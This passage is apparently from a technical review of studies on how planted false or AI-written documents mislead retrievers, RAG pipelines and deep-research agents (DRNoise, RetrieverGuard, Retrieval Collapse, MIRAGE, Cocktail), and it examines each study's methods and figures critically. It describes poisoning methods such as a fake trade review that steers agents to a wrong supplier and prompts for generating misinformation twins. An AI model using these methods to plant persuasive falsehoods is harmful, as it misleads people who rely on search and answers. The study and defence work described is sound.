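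So correct documents help, but the answer is far from a majority vote among the retrieved documents. The rates appear to cover only questions where the search returned the false document, since they have no value for a document that it never returns. If so, they leave out cases where the extra correct documents pushed the false one out of the top five. A newer model, or a less persuasive false document, might give a different result.

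In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which are language models that search many times, take notes and write a report. They used two open-source agents, each with three models, and varied only the number of false documents. Without false documents, no report reached the planted false conclusion. With one false document, 54.7% of reports reached it on average, compared with 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

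Extra false documents may have added so little because often no real source contradicted the false conclusion. Some of these conclusions rested on an invented method or event, and real sources rarely state that such a thing doesn't exist. Extra documents had a larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

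The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion almost as often when the false documents were at the back of the search results (64.5% of reports) as when they were at the front (66.2%).

### DRNoise: one question, with and without one false document

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research tasks built to isolate the effect of a single false document. An agent attempts each task twice with the same question, background corpus and correct evidence, but the second time the corpus also contains one document that states a wrong answer.

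The correct answer is harder to find because no document states it. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to look up suppliers' codes in a directory, match the codes to certificates and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. A second chain of records, based on payment accounts and gate logs, leads to the same supplier, Brindle Components. The two chains are not statistically independent evidence, because the benchmark was designed so that they agree.

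The false document is a short trade-press review that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication, and repeats both of the question's conditions almost word for word. A retrieval model that scores relevance should rank it highly, and in one set of 100 runs with GPT-5.4, the search returned it every time.

All five models used the same search tool, which returned five documents per search. The last column gives conditional deference, the benchmark's term for the percentage of originally correct answers that changed to the planted wrong answer. All figures are averages over three runs.

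| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Changed to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it could solve few of the tasks to begin with. It switched to the planted answer on more than half of the tasks it had solved.

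These are large losses from one document, but the test is close to a worst case. The companies are fictional, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. Each task also has 16 or 17 correct records on average, but only the false document states an answer directly. Replacing one of the chains with a true document that stated the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 of 100 tasks in the same baseline run to 63, even with the false document present. On the real web, some page does state the correct answer to many questions.

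### What the paired design can attribute to the added document

The two corpora for a task differ by only one document, so a large and repeatable difference in accuracy must be caused by that document. The four stronger models lost 66 to 88 points of accuracy, while the standard deviations across runs were at most 4.5 points. The comparison is less certain for a single task, because the models' output is partly random and two runs on the clean corpus would also disagree on some tasks.

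The accuracy loss combines several possible effects of the document, which cannot be separated with this design alone. The document takes one of the five places in a list of results and may push out a useful record. It can also change what the agent searches for next, and therefore every later list. It may lead the agent to stop searching early, or the agent may choose the document's claim over those in the records.

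Losing a useful record is unlikely to be the main cause. An agent that was only missing evidence should give various wrong answers, but these agents mostly gave the planted one. Yes-or-no questions can't show this difference because they have only one wrong answer. Even with those excluded, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on at least 87% of the tasks it had solved in the baseline run. A further control, using a document on the same subject that gives no answer, would directly measure the effect of losing a record.

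Extra experiments with GPT-5.4 help to separate the other causes. In all of them the false claim was still present:

| Change to the test | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 12 |
| A general reminder to verify the answer | 28 |
| The false claim appears in an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| A warning to trust records over summaries | 67 |
| The model gets all the records at once and does not search | 91 |

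The last row shows that GPT-5.4 could usually work out the right answer when it had all the records. In the baseline run, 68 answers had changed from correct to the planted one. Since the model failed only 9 of the 100 tasks when it had all the records, it must have solved at least 59 of those 68. Most of the failures therefore depended on how the agent searched and when it stopped, not on whether it could reason about the records.

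GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, making 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, and it found a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. But it had answered about 80 tasks correctly on the clean corpus, so it often answered correctly without a complete chain, and the reduced searching is probably only part of the explanation.

One task shows the limits of that explanation. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 searched nine times, up from five without it. It found a record showing that a Rook Machining delivery due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. It also found enough records to identify the correct supplier, but it still answered that Rook Machining had delivered everything on time.

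*DRNOISE* also includes a simple model of early stopping. Suppose an agent has to complete m steps to disprove the false claim, and before each step there is a probability s that it gives up and accepts the claim. It then gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The same agent could be right every time on the clean corpus, where no false document leads it to stop early, and still have very poor accuracy once one appears. Allowing it more searches would not help, because it does not use the ones it has. However, nobody measured s or m for the real agents.

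### Recording what the agent saw and did

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the intermediate steps of ten agents that recommended products. Their corpus had 72,039 real web pages and 770 false pages promoting invented brands. They wrote the false pages in three versions. The first simply made the claim, the second put it in a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added apparent support such as ratings and certificates.

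The false share was about 1% each time, but the results differed. In runs where Claude Opus 4.8 had seen an invented brand, it recommended one 30% of the time with the first version, 39% with the second and 52% with the third. For GPT-5.6-sol, a newer model than the one in DRNoise, the figures were 33%, 48% and 47%. Each percentage seems to be based on only about 60 runs, so small differences mean little.

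Counting only the runs in which an agent saw a false page measures how often such pages mislead it, separately from how often it finds them. But each agent's searches determine which pages it sees, so two agents' percentages can cover different questions. An agent that searches more may also find more false pages, and more pages that help it recognise them. Bi and colleagues tested the net effect of more searching with two models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B. Both recommended invented brands less often when they could keep searching than when they had to answer from a single search.

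Warning the agents about false pages in the prompt also helped most of them, though it had little effect on GPT-5.6-sol. Across all ten agents, the warning raised the share of runs in which the agent independently checked the brand from about 2% to 17%. Warned agents checked equally often for all three versions of the false pages, but they still recommended invented brands in 29% of runs with the first version and 39% with the third, which had better-supported claims. A lack of checking therefore cannot explain why the third version misled them more.

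## A false copy of every document: the RetrieverGuard test set

Each false passage in the question-answering tests targeted a particular question. In *RetrieverGuard*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a more general test by making a false copy of every document in a corpus. They gave each document in four BEIR datasets to GPT-3.5-turbo, with the instruction to "make minor changes to the following content to provide a piece of misinformation". Each false copy keeps the subject and style of the original but changes some of its facts. Adding all the copies to a corpus doubles its size.

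The method is cheap and works for any collection of text, and each false copy should differ little from its original apart from the changed facts. But GPT-3.5-turbo made the changes without being given the queries, so they were not aimed at the facts that searchers would ask about.

### How much the rankings suffered

SciFact's queries are claims to check against scientific abstracts, and Climate-FEVER's are claims to check against Wikipedia articles. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, and NFCorpus covers medical searches. Chen and Zhang used the whole corpus for SciFact and NFCorpus, but drew random samples from the other two, which each have more than five million documents in BEIR. In a sample, fewer authentic documents compete for each query, so the starting scores are probably higher than they would be on the full corpus.

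Chen and Zhang kept the original relevance judgments, so every twin counts as irrelevant. They tested two dense retrievers, Stella-1.5B and Stella-400M. They built the twins to evaluate a training method, also called RetrieverGuard, but the figures below are for the models without that training. Scores are nDCG@3 multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Authentic documents | Stella-1.5B without twins | Stella-1.5B with twins | Points lost, 1.5B | Points lost, 400M |
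|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| HotpotQA | 20,000 | 86.9 | 72.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 44.5 | 34.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Climate-FEVER | 10,000 | 34.7 | 27.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

Chen and Zhang describe the average drop as 11.0%, but this figure matches the average loss in points. Stella-1.5B lost 12% of its starting score on SciFact, 17% on HotpotQA, 24% on NFCorpus and 22% on Climate-FEVER, or about 19% on average.

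HotpotQA lost the most points, probably because each question has two relevant articles and nDCG@3 counts only the top three places. If each twin ranks just behind its original, the top three are an original, its twin and the other original, and the score is still 92. If each twin ranks just ahead, the top three contain only one original, in second place, and the score is 39. Under nDCG@10, the second ordering would score 65, because the other original is at rank 4. The measured loss on HotpotQA is also smaller at that depth. Its nDCG@10 fell by 10.9 points, from 90.3 to 79.4, so many of the originals that dropped out of the top three were still in the top ten.

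The larger model was hardly more robust than the smaller one. On HotpotQA, both lost 11.7 points of nDCG@5, the larger falling from 88.9 to 77.2 and the smaller from 86.4 to 74.7, though Chen and Zhang cite these scores as evidence that the larger model was more resilient. The larger model did lose less on NFCorpus and Climate-FEVER, but two models from one family are weak evidence that size helps.

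### From 20% to 200%

In a real collection, some documents have no false counterpart and others have several. To imitate this, Chen and Zhang added twins to SciFact at random, varying their number from 20% to 200% of the number of authentic documents. They ran the test five times and plotted the average nDCG@3 but did not list the values. The untrained Stella-1.5B's score falls as more twins are added.

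The ratio is easy to misread. At 200%, false documents are two thirds of the corpus, and at 20% they are one sixth.

The decline is also hard to interpret because Chen and Zhang do not report the random seeds, the spread between runs, how they drew the twins, or how many twins each relevant document received. The last of these matters most, because SciFact has only 339 positive judgments, so at most 6.5% of its documents are relevant to even one test query. The twins of the other documents can do harm only where their originals already ranked near the top.

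Chen and Zhang had made two full sets of twins, which together come to exactly 200%. If they drew at random from both sets, the twins would have been spread roughly as follows:

| False documents as a share of authentic ones | Number of false documents | Originals with no twin | With one twin | With two twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,037 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 100% | 5,183 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
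| 200% | 10,366 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In that case, much of the decline reflects how many queries have a false competitor. At 20%, most relevant documents have no twin, so their queries lose little and the average stays high. A query whose relevant document does have a twin may lose as much at 20% as at 100%. The average at low ratios also depends on which few dozen relevant documents got twins, so the seeds and the spread would be useful.

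A random draw at 100% adds 5,183 false documents, as the main test does, but it leaves a quarter of the originals without a twin, whereas the main test gives each original exactly one. An experimenter could measure how a ranking changes as false copies accumulate by giving every relevant document one twin, then two, then more, and leaving the rest of the corpus unchanged.

### Does a minor change make a relevant falsehood?

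Suppose a SciFact query claims that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and the relevant abstract reports a trial with 412 patients in which it did. One possible twin says that the drug had no effect, which is the kind of misinformation the test is meant to measure. Another might change only the number of patients, to 421. This twin is as useful as the original for checking the claim, so ranking it first does little harm. The test penalises a model equally for ranking either twin first.

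The prompt allows either kind of change. Chen and Zhang write that their generation strategies included reversing the logic and fabricating data, but the prompt they print includes neither instruction, and they don't report how often each occurred. Only a few of the many facts in a long abstract are relevant to a given query.

Reversing the finding causes a different complication because some SciFact claims are false. The relevant abstract for a false claim refutes it, so a twin that reverses the abstract's finding agrees with the claim in the query, and a retrieval model may rank the twin first simply because its wording fits better. That danger is realistic, since people search for things they wrongly believe, but it differs from failing to detect a changed fact.

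Chen and Zhang do not report that a person or another model checked the twins. They write that an average reader would not easily notice the changes, but they did not test this on readers. They also plot the embeddings of twins and originals in two dimensions and find that the two groups overlap. This supports the claim that the twins stay on topic, but it isn't evidence that they are false, because exact copies would overlap perfectly.

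### Datasets that check their falsehoods

Several datasets from 2026 include such checks, and their error rates give some idea of how many twins might be faulty.

Crude falsehoods give the lowest error rate. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) had a language model write a new document for every search an agent made, and told it to introduce severe errors when the document was supposed to be false. One example presents the composer Claude Debussy as a 17th-century figure who wrote only for the harpsichord. Three annotators judged a sample of 50 documents. They rated documents meant to be false as false in 30 of 31 judgments, but rated documents meant to be true as not factual in 13 of 69. A test that uses AI-written true documents as a control therefore has to check those as well.

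*RAG-Stress*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), used smaller edits tied to a question, changing only the assertion that contained the answer so that the passage supported a chosen wrong answer. Two annotators independently judged each of 1,000 edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. Of these passages, 5.4% did not support the wrong answer and 2.9% still revealed the right one. In all, 11.9% failed at least one of four criteria, which also covered fluency and whether the edit kept the relation the question asked about. The failure rate was highest for HotpotQA, at 14%.

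These faults made little difference to the main result of *RAG-Stress*. Telling language models to trust the documents over their own knowledge made them adopt the wrong answer more often, by 12.3 percentage points with all the checked passages and 12.8 with only the valid ones. But the editing model had the question and a target answer, so its edits were much more likely to be relevant than those of a model that sees only the document.

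The test set most similar to the RetrieverGuard twins is CoverageBench-Negate, which Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. It is built from claims that a good answer should cover and documents known to support each claim. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the opposite of each claim, looked for the words in the document that supported the original claim, and rewrote only those. In one document, it changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that the count often remains elevated.

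This procedure produced a usable edit for only 54.2% of the 116,842 claim-document pairs. The most common failure, in 35.9% of pairs, was that the model found no words supporting the claim. Some of these failures may be model errors, and others may occur because the document supports the claim only indirectly. Either way, a model that isn't told which claim matters seems likely to miss it even more often.

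The 63,372 edits that survived had already passed a check by Llama itself. A second model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each edited document had stopped supporting the original claim, supported the opposite claim and kept its context. It confirmed all three for 78% of the pairs. Two people then rated 120 pairs. One judged that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, while the other put the figure at 58%. They also differed on how often the new claim contradicted the old one (90% and 78%). The researchers deliberately included many pairs that an automatic measure had flagged as doubtful, so these percentages are not estimates for the whole dataset. Still, if careful readers disagree this much about whether a document still supports a claim, a single "false" label for every edited document is too simple.

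Some checks measure whether fabricated text is credible, but credible text can be true. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues generated fabricated evidence for false claims and had experts rate it. The experts found 89.5% of it credible. The method also removes statements that conflict with well-known facts, which makes the evidence more convincing but harder to call false.

None of these rates applies directly to the RetrieverGuard twins, which were written by an older model with a looser prompt. If, for example, a fifth of the SciFact twins left the claim in the query intact, and these hurt the rankings as much as the others did, then 1.8 of the 9.0 points lost would have nothing to do with misinformation about the query. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and reading a few hundred twins of relevant documents alongside their queries would settle it.

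### What nDCG hides

Even with perfect twins, a drop in nDCG doesn't measure how often searchers see false documents, because nDCG treats a false twin like any other irrelevant page. The health track scored harm separately because of this problem. nDCG also misses false documents that rank just below the correct one. If the original ranks first and its twin second, the score is the maximum of 100, even though the two results contradict each other.

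Because every twin has a known original, a more direct measure is how often the model scores the original above its twin. Chen and Zhang do not report this, but Abrishamchian and colleagues do for their edited documents. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 preferred the original in 83.9% of pairs. Two recent dense retrievers, from the Qwen3 and Jina families, did so in 58.1% and 56.3% of pairs. Random choice would give 50%. Each figure covers only the pairs in which that model ranked both versions in its top 1,000, so the set of pairs differs between models.

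BM25's score depends only on word counts and document length, so its better result must come from edits that removed query words or made the documents longer, not from any ability to detect falsehood. A false copy that restored those words would remove the advantage.

In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) ran a similar test on single sentences. Their models included a Stella retriever with 1.5 billion parameters. Each query was the opening of a factual text, and the retriever had to choose between four continuations, one true and three with a small error. One false continuation, for example, calls a "Telegraph Bill" a "Wireless Bill". The best retriever chose the true sentence 33.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice, so Stella did no better than 33.3%. The language models the retrievers were built from typically scored 60% to 70%, but they had the easier task of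 picking the most probable continuation.

Wu and colleagues then added 996 sentences from other items to the choices, and the best retriever's accuracy fell from 33.3% to 26.6%, which they take as a sign that retrievers are sensitive to the number of wrong options. But the retriever had already chosen wrongly two times out of three when the three near copies were the only wrong options. If whole documents behave the same way, most of the loss on SciFact comes from the false copies of the few hundred relevant documents, and the thousands of other false copies add little to it.

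## Raising the AI share step by step: the Retrieval Collapse experiment

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) added the same number of AI-written articles for every query. They started with ten web pages per query and added one article in each of 20 rounds, raising the AI share of the pool from 0% to 66.7%. Chen and Zhang had instead added false twins to SciFact at random, so some queries probably gained several false competitors and others none.

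Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company NAVER expect the web to decline in two stages, a process they call retrieval collapse. First, well-made AI articles crowd out other sources, and then misleading ones get in. Their experiment simulates each stage with a separate set of articles. The two sets never compete in the same pool, so the experiment cannot show that the first stage leads to the second.

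### Two sets of articles

Yu and colleagues drew 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO, searched Google for each one and saved the full text of the top ten pages. Each round then adds one AI-generated document to each question's pool. After r rounds, the AI share is r / (10 + r), which is 33% after five rounds, 50% after ten and 67% after 20.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote all the articles. Yu and colleagues chose it because a content farm would want a cheap model. For each search-optimised article, it merged a random selection of the ten web pages. They prompted it to act as a search optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the pages. For each misleading article, it wrote a clickbait draft without seeing the pages, then followed a second prompt to replace names and numbers with plausible wrong ones.

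A larger model, GPT-5-mini, then compared each document with the reference answer. It classified 51.7% of the web pages, 66.8% of the optimised articles and 38.4% of the misleading ones as correct.

These figures measure how often articles agree with the reference answer, which is different from how often they are true. Half of Google's top results fell short probably because many of them don't contain the answer, not because they are all false. An article that merges several pages has more chances to include the answer, which would explain why the optimised set scored highest. More than a third of the "misleading" articles still agreed with the reference answer, presumably because the rewriting changed some other fact.

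### Pool, exposure and citation rates

Yu and colleagues track the AI articles with three rates:

- The pool contamination rate is the AI share of all the documents available for a question.
- The exposure contamination rate is the AI share of the top ten results.
- The citation contamination rate is the AI share of the documents that the answering model cites.

Suppose a question has ten web pages and 20 AI articles. Eight of the AI articles rank in the top ten, and the answer cites four documents, three of which are AI articles. AI articles then make up 67% of the pool, 80% of the top ten and 75% of the citations.

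BM25 and a GPT-5-nano reranker each ranked every pool. On the web pages alone they were about equally good, with nDCG@5 of 0.613 for BM25 and 0.625 for the reranker. GPT-5-nano also wrote answers from the top ten documents, and GPT-5-mini checked the answers.

| Articles added | Ranker | AI share of the pool | AI share of the top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
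| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Reranker | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Optimised | BM25 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| Optimised | BM25 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| Optimised | BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Optimised | Reranker | 33% | 45% | 53% | 70.2% |
| Optimised | Reranker | 50% | 76% | 79% | 70.9% |
| Optimised | Reranker | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 67.9% |
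| Misleading | BM25 | 50% | 24% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 67% | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading | Reranker | 33% | under 0.1% | 0% | 66.6% |
| Misleading | Reranker | 50% | under 0.1% | 0% | 69.0% |
| Misleading | Reranker | 67% | under 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

Optimised articles came to dominate the results, but the answers hardly changed. Misleading articles appeared in the results to some extent under BM25 but hardly at all under the reranker.

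### Exposure compared with chance

If two thirds of a pool is AI-written, a random ordering fills about two thirds of the top ten with AI articles. Against that baseline, 81% is a moderate preference for the optimised articles, and the 19% exposure under BM25 is strong suppression of the misleading ones. Yu and colleagues call that 19% a critical vulnerability, but it isn't evidence that BM25 favours misleading articles. Two misleading articles in the top ten may still be too many for someone reading the results.

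A random ordering is also a better guide than the raw percentages to how the preference develops. After five rounds there are only five AI articles to find, so they can fill at most half of the top ten, and an exposure of 43% means that 4.3 of the five got in. Dividing the number of places each kind of document won by the number of such documents gives the chance that any one of them reached BM25's top ten:

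| Document | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised article | 86% | 68% | 40% |
| Web page competing with optimised articles | 57% | 32% | 19% |
| Misleading article | 28% | 24% | 9% |
| Web page competing with misleading articles | 86% | 76% | 81% |

After both 10 and 20 rounds, an optimised article was about twice as likely as a web page to reach the top ten. The rise in exposure from 68% to 81% between those rounds therefore came from the larger number of optimised articles, not from a growing preference for them.

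Between rounds 10 and 20, the number of misleading articles doubled, but the average number in BM25's top ten fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Yu and colleagues do not explain the fall. It may have happened because BM25's scores depend on the IDF of each word and the average document length, which both change as articles are added to the collection. Twenty articles on one question could make its key words too common to count for much. If the scores were fixed, adding articles could not lower the average, because each new article in the top ten would replace either a web page or another article. If the change in IDF is the cause, the 19% depends partly on which collection Yu and colleagues used to calculate it.

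### What the reranker may have noticed

After 20 rounds, misleading articles held only about nine of the reranker's 10,000 places (ten for each of 1,000 questions). This looks almost too good, because the reranker had to rank practically every web page, including those without the answer, above practically every misleading article, including the 38% that gave the right answer. A model that was judging correctness would have ranked more of those correct articles above web pages without the answer.

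It seems more likely that the misleading articles shared a trait that was easy to spot. GPT-5-nano wrote them without the web pages, so they may have drifted from the question, and clickbait may read differently from Google's top ten results. Yu and colleagues instead credit the reranker with detecting low quality. That may be partly right, but detecting low quality is a different skill from detecting a false claim in a good article.

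The two sets differ in their prompts and access to the web pages as well as in their facts, so the gap between 81% and 19% exposure cannot be attributed to falsehood. A cleaner comparison would change only the answer in each optimised article. The false twins in RetrieverGuard come close to this.

The same small model, GPT-5-nano, wrote, reranked and cited the articles, so it might have favoured its own prose. This can't explain most of the optimised articles' success, because BM25 has no such bias and exposed slightly more of them than the reranker did after 20 rounds. It could explain why the answering model cited them even more often than their exposure would suggest, but so could the fact that more of them contained the answer. The reranker was tested only on misleading articles that a small model wrote from a generic prompt. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not simulate expert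 manipulation, and a stronger writer might get many more misleading articles past the reranker.

### AI-written is not the same as false

All three rates depend only on who wrote a document, so an optimised article with the right answer adds as much to "contamination" as a misleading one with a dangerous error. After 20 rounds with the misleading set, the pool contamination rate is 67%, but only about 12 of the 30 documents in the pool (41%) are AI articles that GPT-5-mini judged incorrect. Some of those 12 may lack the answer rather than give a false one, so the share of false documents is probably even lower.

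The experiment counts all the web pages as uncontaminated, whatever they contain. About half of them failed the same correctness check. Some may also be AI-written, since they came from a recent Google search, so the true AI share at the start is probably above zero.

The high exposure rates also don't establish source bias. The prompt for the optimised articles included instructions to use the keywords that BM25 scores highly, and a human given the same instructions might have written articles that ranked as high. Isolating a bias toward AI prose requires comparing human and AI texts with the same meaning.

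### Why the answers hardly changed

Yu and colleagues describe the pools full of optimised articles as "deceptively healthy", because accuracy stays near 70% while the system draws less on its original sources. But the stable accuracy is unsurprising, because the optimised articles combine the same ten web pages, so they add little new information, and they contain the right answer more often than those pages do.

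It is less clear whether diversity collapsed, because the rates measure authorship, not how many independent sources the results draw on. Ten AI articles that each merge several pages could carry information from all ten originals, or they could all repeat one page's mistake and make it look well supported. The second possibility is worrying, but counting AI articles doesn't show how often it happens.

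With BM25 and the misleading articles, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues take as confirmation that pollution harms the answers. But with their reranker, accuracy also varied, between 66.6% and 69.0%, even though almost no misleading articles reached the top ten and the answering model worked from practically the same ten web pages every time. Because accuracy varied by 2.4 points with no real change in the evidence, the 2.6-point fall with BM25 is hard to interpret. There may still be a small effect, since accuracy with BM25 fell at every reported step.

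If there is, deception may not be the main cause. The answering model cited misleading articles only 0.5% of the time, but those articles had pushed about two of the ten web pages out of its evidence, so it may have lacked useful information from those pages. A model can also absorb a claim without citing it, so the low citation rate doesn't rule out deception. There is also no score for the answering model without documents, so we can't tell how much of its 68% accuracy came from memory.

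### Varying the share after retrieval

Several studies of question-answering systems raise the share of false documents at a later point, among the documents meant for the answering model. Their percentages are not directly comparable to the pool contamination rate because they are shares of a different set of documents.

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions that require facts from several documents. Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents, to which they added one, two or three AI-written documents that all supported the same wrong answer. With three false documents added to ten Wikipedia documents, 23% of the total were false. But the ordinary systems they tested gave the answering model only the five documents most similar to the question, so anywhere from 0% to 60% of the documents it read could be false.

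A single false document caused most of the loss in accuracy. On HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave an exact match for 18.9% of questions with no documents and 49.9% with retrieval from the clean set. Adding one false document to the ten true ones lowered this to 19.3%, which removed nearly all the benefit of retrieval.

The defence that Jiang and colleagues propose breaks documents into short factual statements, scores each for credibility and builds a chain of evidence from the best ones. Its accuracy barely changed when the number of false documents rose from one to three, and one version improved slightly on HotpotQA. In that comparison, however, every Wikipedia document had a credibility score of 10 and every false document a score of 1, so adding false documents should have had little effect. When a language model had to estimate credibility, the same version's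 accuracy with one false document fell from 55.1% to 32.3%, and another version's fell from 53.4% to 40.3%, though both still beat ordinary retrieval.

Jiang and colleagues took their method of writing false documents from *CrAM* (2024), which describes a defence that makes a model pay less attention to documents with low credibility scores. The *CrAM* test gave the answering model four true documents and one to three false ones, so 20% to 43% of the documents were false. The test did not use a retriever, and the false documents never replaced true ones.

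*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a defence unrelated to the biomedical test of the same name, instead kept the total fixed. Its systems answered from 20 passages, of which none, half or all were false versions. GPT-4o-mini made these by altering a fact, contradicting a claim, slanting the framing or inventing details, while leaving much of the passage unchanged. The score below, for GPT-5-mini, combines the share of an answer's claims that a web search supports with the number of supported claims, and is averaged over four sets of questions that call for long answers.

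| System | No passages | 0% false | 50% false | 100% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 70.3 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 37.7 |
| With the MIRAGE defence | – | 83.6 | 80.5 | 73.7 |

The first ten false passages lowered the score with ordinary retrieval by 28 points, and the next ten lowered it by another 17. With half the passages correct, the model did much worse than with no passages. Three measurements are too few to locate the share of false passages at which retrieval becomes worse than no retrieval, but a straight line between the results at 0% and 50% would put it at about 22%.

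The defence checks which claims in different passages support or contradict each other, and blocks retrieval if the evidence looks unreliable. In a separate test, it blocked retrieval for every query whose passages were all false. The score of 73.7 therefore mostly measures how well GPT-5-mini answers without retrieved passages, with some help from a more cautious prompt, rather than how well it reasons through false evidence.

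A smaller test shows why the starting point of such a curve also needs checking. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o three Wikipedia passages per question and replaced them one at a time with false ones. Of the 74 questions that the model had answered correctly from memory, it got 28 wrong with no false passages, 31 with one, 34 with two and 42 with three. It therefore made two-thirds as many errors with no false passages as with three. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically selected Wikipedia passages contained noise or incomplete evidence.

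The main differences between these shares are as follows:

| Test | Denominator of the share | Range | What else changes as the share rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Ten web pages plus the AI articles | 0–67%, AI-written | The pool grows, and the ranker picks ten documents |
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 or 20 true documents plus the false ones | 5–23%, false | The pool grows, and ordinary systems pass on five documents |
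| *CrAM* | Four true documents plus the false ones, all given to the model | 20–43%, false | The evidence gets longer |
| Eletter and colleagues | 20 passages given to the model | 0%, 50% and 100%, false | Each false passage removes a true one |
| Yigit-Sert | Three passages given to the model | 0–100%, false | Each false passage removes a Wikipedia passage |

Combining exposure from one kind of test with the effect on answers from the other may give a poor estimate of the harm. After 20 rounds, misleading articles made up 19% of BM25's top ten. A straight line through the MIRAGE results would put the drop in score at about 11 points for that share, but Yu and colleagues measured a drop of 2.6, which may be partly noise. The two tests used different questions, models and scores, so their results would not be expected to match closely. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the kind of false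 document matters at least as much as the share. The MIRAGE passages were real search results with a few details changed, while the misleading articles were written by a model that had never seen the search results, and the answering model almost never cited these articles.

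## True AI rewrites as a control: the Cocktail benchmark

A retrieval model can rank a false AI-generated article above a correct human page because it is insensitive to the changed fact, or because of source bias. The RetrieverGuard test cannot distinguish these causes, because every document Chen and Zhang added was an AI rewrite meant to be false.

The missing control is a true twin, an AI rewrite that keeps the original's meaning. Suppose false twins outrank their originals in 60% of pairs. If true twins also do so in 60% of pairs, the changed fact made no difference. If true twins outrank their originals in 75% of pairs, the error lowered the false twins' rate by 15 points, so the model responds to the fact, but too weakly to offset its bias toward AI text. If the rate for true twins is only 50%, the model has no such bias and the error itself raised the false twins' scores, perhaps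 because the new wording fits the query better.

### How Cocktail makes its twins

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a true AI rewrite of each document in 16 datasets, 15 of which are established collections such as MS MARCO and SciFact. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, rewrote the documents without seeing the queries, so it could not tailor the text to them. Each rewrite has the same relevance judgments as its original. In SciFact, a retriever therefore searches 10,366 documents instead of 5,183, and every relevant abstract also has a relevant rewrite.

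Llama 2 refused to rewrite some documents, especially in Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on contentious questions. In these cases, the twin is an exact copy of the human text, so a retriever gives both the same score and the pair can't reveal a preference.

A rewriting model might also have learned the answer to a query in training and add it to the text. The sixteenth dataset, NQ-UTD, guards against this with 80 questions about events from November 2023 to January 2024, such as who won a new basketball award. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, which had a knowledge cutoff of April 2023, answered none correctly. The 800 documents came from Google, Reddit, Wikipedia and similar sites about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so a few of those treated as human-written may be AI-written.

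### Whether the twins keep their meaning

Dai and colleagues checked the twins in three ways. First, they compared embeddings and found an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between an original and its twin, against 0.71 for random pairs. As with the RetrieverGuard embeddings, this shows only that the twins stay on topic.

Second, people judged which version was more relevant to a query. They called the two equal in 95.9% of cases and split the rest almost evenly. The percentages suggest they saw about 20 pairs per dataset.

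Third, the researchers ran retrieval models on the human documents alone and on the AI rewrites alone. Scores were usually close. ANCE, a dense retriever from 2020, had an nDCG@1 of 38.7 on SciFact's human abstracts and 39.3 on the rewrites (scores are multiplied by 100). Some gaps were much larger on datasets with few queries. On Touché-2020, which has 49 queries, one model scored 55.1 on the human documents and 38.8 on the rewrites, while another scored 43.9 and 55.1, so much of the difference may be chance. But CQADupStack, a collection of forum questions, has 1,563 queries, and all 11 models did worse on its rewrites, by up to 5.3 points, so rewriting seems to have lost something from the originals.

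None of these checks compares the facts in the two versions. The rewrites are "true" only in the sense that nobody asked the model for falsehoods, and a small model from 2023 surely introduced some errors.

### Relative Delta and its factor of two

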